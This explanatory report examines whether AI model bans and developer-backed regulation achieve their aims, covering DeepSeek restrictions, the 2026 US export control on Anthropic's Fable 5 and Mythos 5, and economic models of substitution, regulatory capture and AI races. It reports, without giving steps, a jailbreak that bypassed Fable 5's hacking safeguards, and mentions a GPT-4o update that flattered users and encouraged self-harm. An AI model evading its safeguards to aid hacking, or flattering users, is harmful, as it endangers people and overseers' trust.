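# Do bans on specific AI models, and the regulation AI developers ask for, achieve their stated aims?

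## What model bans and developer-backed regulation are meant to do

A model ban is a government measure that stops some or all people from using a named AI model, or any model from a named developer. Between January 2025 and October 2026, authorities in Italy, South Korea and the United States restricted the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

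Over the same years, some AI developers have asked governments to regulate their industry. They have supported safety laws and, in some cases, controls on the export of advanced chips. Critics say such rules end up serving the firms that asked for them, which economists call regulatory capture. For both bans and developer-backed rules, the question is whether the measure achieved what its sponsors said it would or only moved users, money and risk elsewhere.

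### Five ways to restrict a model

The word "ban" covers at least five instruments, and they differ most in whom they bind.

An export control is a rule requiring a government licence before a technology reaches foreign persons or countries. The US Commerce Department imposed one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company now needs a licence for dealings that previously needed none. The law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the requirement covered access by any foreign person worldwide. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because American law treats giving them a controlled technology as a "deemed export". The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about specific trading partners, but Just Security, an online law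 journal, called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, identified it in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The control's legal footing is unsettled. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a model a question and receives a reply.

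A procurement ban binds only government bodies and, in some cases, their contractors. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which Congress created in 2018, judges whether a supplier endangers national security and makes recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security can then exclude the supplier from civilian agencies, the Department of Defense from defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from the intelligence services, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). In October 2026, Homeland Security used this power to order civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers contractors and subcontractors, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, and other companies'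 products built with DeepSeek's models. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

State governments can do the same on a smaller scale. Virginia's governor barred DeepSeek from state devices and networks in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supplier is a similar measure, and its effects can extend well into the private sector. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, a law-firm note, advised federal contractors to list every use of Anthropic's technology, including in their commercial operations.

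A data-protection order binds the company that handles personal data, not its users. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority restricted two DeepSeek companies from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, which suggests that such an order can be hard to enforce against a firm with no local presence.

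Removing an app from app stores stops new downloads but doesn't affect phones that already have it. In February 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from South Korea's app stores while the country's Personal Information Protection Commission reviewed how the company handled user data, as DW reported in *DeepSeek* (2025).

The mildest instrument is a staged release, in which a developer launches a model to selected customers first, here at a government's request that has no legal force. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described a tighter arrangement, in which the administration would approve customers case by case. A company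 can in principle refuse such a request, but OpenAI may not have felt free to do so, because the Commerce Department had shown two weeks earlier what it could order.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

How much a ban can accomplish depends heavily on where the model is kept. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The file for a hosted model stays on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, which receive users' requests over the internet and send back only the replies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their code and training data. It places Claude 4 and GPT-5 on the closed side and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 on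 the open side.

A developer can easily and quickly shut off a model it hosts. Anthropic received the Commerce directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was removing access (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The directive concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

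Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably stop existing copies from running or spreading. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model also loses the ability to update safety filters, revoke access, watch for misuse or shut the system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

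Governments and websites can still limit the use of open-weight models, though they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters many casual users, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. A government can also forbid its own staff to run the model.

DeepSeek runs a hosted chatbot and also publishes its models' weights. Text that an official types into DeepSeek's app goes to servers in China, but an official can run the downloaded weights on an agency computer without sending DeepSeek anything. The American order covers both uses, so the risk of data going to China can justify only part of it.

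Open-weight models also limit how long any ban on a hosted model can matter. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a combined index of benchmarks, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For cyber capabilities, it put the lag at six to seven months in October. If those lags held, a government that kept its adversaries away from every leading hosted model would gain about half a year before they could download one equally good at hacking. A ban on a single developer's models would gain less if a rival's hosted model could do the same things.

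### What governments say they want

The most ambitious aim is to keep a capability from adversaries. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters story published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The staged release of GPT-5.6 had a related purpose. TechSpot reported that the administration wanted American intelligence agencies to find potential threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. The purpose there was to gain time, and a delay of a few weeks might be enough. Lutnick's aim is harder to meet, because it fails if adversaries can get the same help from another model. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5,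 could do what had alarmed the government.

Data protection is a narrower aim and easier to check, because the test is whether the data stopped flowing. Italy's data protection authority said it acted to protect Italian users' data. Homeland Security worried that the Chinese state, which has broad legal access to private companies' infrastructure, could obtain whatever federal employees typed into DeepSeek's app and gain "actionable intelligence on US persons and/or government programs".

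Bans are also meant to protect government systems from software that may itself be unsafe, a separate aim that official notices tend to combine with data protection. Woollacott reported that Homeland Security suspected DeepSeek's models might contain malware or other security flaws. Virginia's order cited studies that had found unencrypted data transmission and a vulnerability to jailbreaks, which make a model answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. Unlike the concern about Chinese servers, this one can also apply to a copy downloaded to an agency's own machine.

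Some bans are also meant to force a fix. South Korea's regulator said DeepSeek's app could return after "improvements and remedies". For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the main evidence of this aim is how the Commerce Department relaxed its controls. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a safeguard bypass in Fable 5, though it said the letter gave no details. Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, having determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he then withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. Both explanations of the order could be true, since the government may have feared that foreign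 military intelligence would use the bypass. But the two aims need separate tests, because repairing the safeguard would deal with the bypass and might do little to stop foreign military intelligence from using the models.

The aim of getting a model fixed also suits hosted models far better than open ones, because a hosted model's developer can repair it for all users at once. The publisher of open weights can only release a new version and hope people switch.

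### What developers say they want

One of the three main reasons developers give for supporting regulation is to reduce catastrophic risk, such as a large cyberattack or a biological weapon built with a model's help. Anthropic objected to the June order in its own case, but in the same statement it said that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

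Another aim is to set minimum duties for every developer, so that a careful company does not lose business to a careless one. OpenAI made a related but more modest request for "a repeatable process for future model releases". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the limited launch was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company wanted rules it could plan around instead of new requests at each launch.

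The last aim is to keep a national lead, which is the usual argument for export controls on chips. Governments share this aim, and Lutnick cited American AI leadership when he lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It can conflict with the other two aims, because a safety duty that binds only domestic developers slows them but not their foreign rivals.

All three aims suit an established American developer. Minimum standards cost a large company proportionately less than a small one, and a national lead means weaker foreign competition. This overlap is a reason to check the results, but it doesn't show whether the developers are sincere. The same suspicion applies to governments, since a country competing with China in AI has reasons other than privacy to discourage Chinese products.

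### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about these measures often treat three separate questions as one: whether the authorities carried out a measure, whether it achieved its stated aim, and who benefited commercially.

South Korea's action against DeepSeek shows that a measure can be carried out and still meet its aim only in part. The authorities had the app removed from Apple's and Google's stores to protect users' data until DeepSeek complied with Korean law. *South Korea Suspends DeepSeek From App Stores*, published by Silicon UK, noted that installed copies still worked and that anyone could still reach the chatbot through a browser. This was a gap in the measure rather than circumvention, which means continued use by people whom a ban covers. These facts do not show whether anyone gained commercially. That would take figures on what Koreans used when they could not download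 DeepSeek, which may have been an American chatbot, a Korean one, or DeepSeek's own website.

A rival may also profit from a ban that fully achieves its security aim, and the rival's profit does not show that the aim was a pretext.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Official documents and news reports are good evidence of whether and how a government acted, including the date, the legal basis and who was covered. They are weaker evidence of whether the action worked, because most of the information comes from the parties involved. Anthropic has described the bypass behind the June order as narrow and minor, and says it received the government's evidence only by word of mouth, so outsiders have little they can use to check either side's account.

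Economic theory can predict which firms should gain when a product is withdrawn, and under what conditions a rule hurts small firms more than large ones. It cannot predict the sizes of these effects, such as the diversion ratio, which is the share of a withdrawn product's use that moves to a particular substitute.

Measuring the size of these effects requires usage and market data. A common measure is token share, a model's share of all the text a platform processes, counted in word fragments called tokens. Token share can show which models people on that platform switched to, but seldom why. For example, OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic disabled Fable 5, so a shift in usage that summer could have more than one cause. The figures also miss models that people run on their own machines. Casper and colleagues stress that open-weight use is hard to track, which matters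 here because open-weight models are an obvious alternative for anyone who has lost access to a hosted model.

Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others, are better at identifying causes. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares how the affected group and an unaffected group changed over the same period. If programmers who lost a model wrote 10 per cent less code and similar programmers who kept it wrote 2 per cent less, the estimated effect is a fall of 8 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if both groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also measures only how losing the model affected programmers, not whether a foreign intelligence service lost anything.

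Lobbying records show what a company asked for, when, and how much it spent. They rarely reveal its motive, since a company may support a bill because it fears catastrophe or because it wants to burden its competitors.

The outcomes of laws and chip controls come closest to the aims themselves, but they too are limited as evidence. Researchers can count published safety plans, reported incidents or seized shipments. Catastrophes, however, are so rare that a few years without one would be likely with or without the law, so their absence is weak evidence that the law worked.

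## What economic theory predicts

When a government bans one of many competing AI models, some of the model's users will go without a replacement, some will evade the ban, and the rest will switch to another product. Whether the ban reduces harm depends on how many users do each and on how dangerous the other products are.

### Where displaced users go

When the price of product A rises, some customers stop buying it. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines the diversion ratio as the fraction of those customers who switch to product B. Competition authorities rely on this ratio to judge mergers, because two firms that would otherwise lose customers to each other can raise prices once they combine. Economists say that customers who leave and buy nothing have gone to the "outside good".

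A small price rise drives away only the customers who were close to leaving anyway, whereas a ban also displaces the most loyal ones, who may have different second choices. In one set of data on car sales, Conlon and Mortimer found that buyers' second choices implied about 30 per cent less switching to none of the cars in the data than small price changes did. Price data could therefore mislead forecasts of a ban's effects. When retailers want to merge, Britain's competition authority asks customers what they would do if the store closed, and that question is a better guide to the effects of a ban.

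Without such data, a common shortcut is to assume that displaced users switch to the remaining products in proportion to market share. If the banned model had 20 per cent of the market and a rival had 40 per cent, the rival would gain half of the displaced users. This assumption tends to understate how many users switch to the closest substitutes. A programmer who loses a good coding model will probably look for another one, even if its market share is small.

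### How much harm a ban removes

Count all the use a model had before a ban as 1. Afterwards a share *s* of it stops, a share *e* continues in evasion of the ban, and shares *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on move to substitutes. These cover every possibility, so

s + e + Σ dⱼ = 1

where Σ means adding up over all the substitutes. Each substitute also has a relative hazard *h*ⱼ, which is the harm it causes per unit of use compared with the banned model. A relative hazard of 0.8 means a fifth less harm, and 1.2 means a fifth more. If evaders cause as much harm as before, the fraction of harm that the ban removes is

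R = 1 − e − Σ dⱼhⱼ

The 1 is the original harm, and the other terms are the harm that remains. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Where the use goes | Share | Relative hazard | Harm that remains | Harm that remains if the riskier substitute's hazard is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evades the ban | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safer substitute | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
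| Riskier substitute | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.82 | 1.08 |

The two cases differ only in the danger of a product that attracts one in five displaced users. In the first case R is 0.18, so the ban removes only 18 per cent of the harm, even though just a tenth of users evade it. In the second case R is −0.08, so the ban increases the harm by 8 per cent.

Because the shares add up to 1, the formula is equivalent to R = s + Σ dⱼ(1 − hⱼ). A ban's net reduction in harm is all the harm previously caused by people who stop, plus the reduction from people who move to something safer, minus the increase from people who move to something worse. In the example, the ban leaves total harm unchanged when the riskier substitute's hazard is 2.1.

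A ban therefore works best when the model has no close substitute, because many users then stop, or when the substitutes are safer. Low evasion usually helps too, but only if the people who would have evaded the ban stop or switch to something safer. Someone who would otherwise switch to the product with a hazard of 2.5 does less harm by continuing to use the banned model.

A ban can also reduce harm by forcing the developer to fix the model. Suppose the ban in the second case lasts one month, during which harm rises by 8 per cent, and the model then returns with a fix that cuts its harm by 30 per cent. Average harm over the year falls by about 27 per cent. The ban caused this reduction only if the developer would not have made the same fix without it.

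The relative hazard of a substitute depends on the aim of the ban. If the aim is to keep data off servers in China, a chatbot hosted in America has a relative hazard of zero, so every switch to it fully achieves the aim. If the aim is to deny attackers help with hacking, a rival model that hacks equally well has a relative hazard of 1, so switching to it achieves nothing. A ban on DeepSeek's app for privacy reasons can therefore succeed where a ban on one of several models that hack equally well would fail, even if users respond to both bans in the same way.

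The shares should also describe harmful use, which may be very different from ordinary use. If a model has a thousand users, ten of them attackers, and everyone except the attackers obeys a ban, the model's traffic falls by about 99 per cent with no reduction in harm. Determined users are probably more likely than casual ones to evade a ban, so usage data from the general public will tend to overstate the ban's effect on determined users.

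A ban benefits the developers whose models users switch to, regardless of how hazardous those models are. The maker of the safer substitute gains 60 per cent of the displaced use in both cases, even though the ban backfires in one of them.

### How rivals respond

The formula treats each product's hazard as fixed, but holding back one developer may change how carefully the others work.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A laboratory that moves faster has a better chance of winning the market but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. In the main scenario, each uses 50 per cent of its computing power for this research, and the probability of catastrophe is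 75 per cent. If one laboratory almost stops this research, the others reduce their shares only to 35 per cent, and the probability falls to 57 per cent. A rule that made all three slow down as much as that one laboratory would cut the probability to 6 per cent. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves about 27 per cent of the common rule's benefit.

These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. Gan took the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other inputs so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The comparison between one laboratory and all three is more useful than the probabilities, but it probably makes model bans look more effective than they are, because a ban restricts customers' access but not research. A laboratory could even use the computing power freed by a ban for research.

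Rivals might not slow down. In Gan's model, their response to a small amount of restraint depends on the ratio of the prize for winning to what each surviving laboratory keeps anyway. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if that ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. Even when the leader finds it worthwhile to pause, the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up. A ban that held back only the leader's research would then delay the frontier by no more than the length of its lead.

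A ban may also change how the banned developer behaves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered a chance to catch up. A game is weak evidence about how companies behave, but the result suggests that a ban that puts a developer behind could make its next product riskier.

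Permanently removing a laboratory from the race has a larger effect in these models. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, because each laboratory has fewer rivals to beat. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms shift the industry's resources from safety to speed. But Gan assumes that the removed laboratory's computing power disappears with it. If rivals bought its chips and hired its researchers, the benefit would be smaller.

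Competition between AI developers' business customers can have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to firms that build products on its AI. Those firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition between them generally increases the provider's investment in safety. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns developers racing to be first, but it means policymakers cannot assume that less competition always makes AI safer.

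### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. This is the classic theory of why firms ask for rules. The article is also the usual starting point for theories of regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

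Stigler argued that an industry can seek four main benefits from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, and help with fixing prices. He expected firms to prefer control over entry to money, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. When he wrote, for example, the American airline regulator had not let any new major carrier start since it was created in 1938.

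A model ban most resembles a restriction on a substitute. Stigler's main example was the limits that American states placed in the early 1930s on how much trucks, which competed with railways, could weigh or carry. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, limits were looser where the average rail journey was longer, because trucks were less of a threat there. They were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better, so the railways' interests explain only part of the pattern.

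Producers tend to win contests over regulation because a small group with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little (ProMarket's 2021 retrospective on Stigler). AI regulation may be especially prone to capture by industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

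Regulatory capture doesn't always favour the largest firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. On his theory, AI start-ups might win exemptions from a law that a large developer had asked for. A critic writing in ProMarket thinks Stigler overclaimed in saying that regulation serves industry "as a rule". The refiners' quotas also suggest that firms in an industry rarely all want the same thing.

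Capture theory doesn't explain how rules that benefit a few firms win public support. Yandle (1983) offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, after reviewing regulations for the US government and finding, to his surprise, that companies sometimes wanted to keep costly rules. In his example, Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. In AI, the Baptists could be researchers who fear a catastrophe and the bootleggers could be firms that would profit from the rule, though one company may include both.

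The Sunday laws also illustrate the harm formula. Drinkers who went to a bootlegger instead of a bar were switching to a substitute, possibly a more dangerous one. This displaced drinking gave the bootleggers their profits and stopped the laws from achieving the Baptists' aim.

### When a costly rule pays

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one large firm and many rivals too small to influence the price. When a new rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, they produce less and the market price rises. The large firm gains if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost.

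How far the price rises depends on how customers and rivals respond. Let σ be the large firm's market share. Let ε be the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1 per cent, and εₛ the percentage rise in the rivals' output. For a small change,

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)]

Suppose the large firm has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2.5. The expression in square brackets then equals 2. A rule that adds $2 per million tokens to the rivals' costs raises the price by $1, and the large firm gains if its own costs rise by less than that. If customers are three times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only 50 cents. Customers who can easily switch to a free open-weight model are probably sensitive to price, so AI developers may find it harder to profit this way than firms in many older industries.

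Salop and Scheffman named product standards and government regulation as ways to raise rivals' costs. They noted that a mandatory standard could exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing, for example if its product already complies.

Many compliance costs, however, are fixed. Writing a safety plan costs roughly the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million, so this cost need not affect the price a surviving firm charges. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can still gain from a fixed cost if the cost drives a rival out or keeps one from entering. The firm can gain even when its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals' or more.

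For example, suppose three identical firms each earn $56 million before fixed costs of $40 million, which leaves them $16 million each. A rule then adds $17 million to each firm's fixed costs. If all three stayed, each would lose $1 million, so one leaves. If the two survivors now earn $100 million each before fixed costs, each keeps $43 million, which is $27 million more than before the rule. A firm would support the rule on these grounds only if it expected to be one of the survivors.

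### Who bears the cost

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 million a year and 0.1 per cent for one that takes in $5 billion, so the smaller firm spends a hundred times as large a share of its revenue on compliance.

If the law exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, the $50 million firm pays nothing and the $5 billion firm still pays 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The heaviest burden, 1 per cent of revenue, falls on a firm that has just reached the threshold. The exemption protects start-ups, but the law still takes a larger share of revenue from mid-sized challengers than from the largest developers, and those challengers may be the competitors the largest developers fear most. The exemption also gives a firm just below the threshold a reason not to grow, because going from $499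 million to $501 million would add $2 million of revenue and $5 million of costs.

Exempting developers with low revenue can also weaken the law's effect on safety, because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it sold anything. If users then moved from regulated developers to exempt ones, the harm formula would apply to the law as it does to a ban.

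A law can also divide duties between companies that build general models and companies that adapt them for particular uses, such as medicine. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard imposed only on the companies that adapt models can make products less safe. The company that builds the model knows the law will force the adapting company to reach the minimum, so it can cut its own spending on safety.

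As a small example in this framework, suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns the developer 1 and the specialist 1, and adding *x* units costs a firm *x*²/2. Without regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each firm makes a profit of 1.5. Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to ensure that the product reaches a level of at least 1.8. The developer does best by adding nothing, so the specialist has to add all 1.8 units. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, the developer's profit rises to 1.8, and the specialist's profit falls to 0.18. A developer that asks the government to "regulate uses, not models" could therefore profit from a rule that makes its technology less safe.

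Regulating both firms can reverse the result. If the developer must add at least 1.2 units of safety and the final product must reach 2.4, safety rises to 2.4 and each firm makes 1.68, more than either made without regulation. Unregulated firms spend too little on safety because half of the benefit of each firm's spending goes to the other. Under the rule, each firm can count on the other to do its part.

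### Self-interest and good rules

That last case is one reason a self-interested motive doesn't make a rule bad. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. American banking reforms in 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but they also led many smaller banks to leave the market.

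Developers also have a selfish reason to want limits that bind them. In Gan's model, the laboratories' joint profits are highest under the common rule that cuts the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent, because a catastrophe would destroy their businesses too. None would keep to that pace voluntarily, since each could gain by speeding up while the others held back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) similarly conclude in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can push firms to release AI too early even when their joint interests match society's. Bueno de Mesquita said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

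This also weakens the charge of hypocrisy against developers that call AI dangerous while racing to build it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm just as badly if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. A company in that position could sincerely want a law to stop the race, though its public statements might sound no different from those of a company trying to burden its rivals.

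A rule's contents are more informative, because some safety rules do not limit how fast laboratories develop AI. In September 2026, for example, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no such limit. Gan tests the effect of measures like these if they lead each laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The laboratories respond by developing AI faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall to about 4 per cent if they also faced a common limit on speed.

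A law requiring AI developers to reveal their internal capabilities could slow the race between them, even if it did not limit how fast they develop models. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace without any government limit, because each knows that a rival will respond if it speeds up. This is harder when a firm can hide its most advanced models until release, because it can build a larger lead before rivals react. But the result depends on firms thinking the danger is serious; when the risk is low enough, they race even if each can see everything the other is doing.

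## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, and gave it strict filters to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department put both models under an export control that lasted 18 days.

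### From launch to return

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it could dull America's technological edge. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government review before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. Trump added that nothing in this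 part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Agencies had 60 days to set this up, so no agreed procedure existed when Fable 5 came out.

Officials nevertheless told Anthropic that its launch would be the first test case for the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

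Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. He required the company to get an individual licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic shut both models off that night but kept its older ones running.

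Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, but he kept the control on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios reported. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and customers began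 getting Fable 5 back on 1 July.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's restriction depended on a user's legal status as well as location. Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore barred, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply.

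Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Stanciuc explained in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) that sorting users was impractical because customers in many countries share the same cloud service. Many people also reached the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig warned that a coding tool or a sales platform could pass a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without that person logging in to Anthropic's service.

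Any mistake could bring penalties, so switching the models off for everyone was the only quick way for Anthropic to be sure of complying. Lutnick's list of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Sacks added that the government wanted to lift the export control once Anthropic had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says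 Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Another told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

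Anthropic's side disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known.

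Anthropic later tested other models and said that many less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

The two sides may disagree less about the alleged refusal than it seems. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A company can decline to withdraw a product and still be willing to fix it, so Sacks may have been right that the company refused to withdraw the model but wrong that it refused to fix it.

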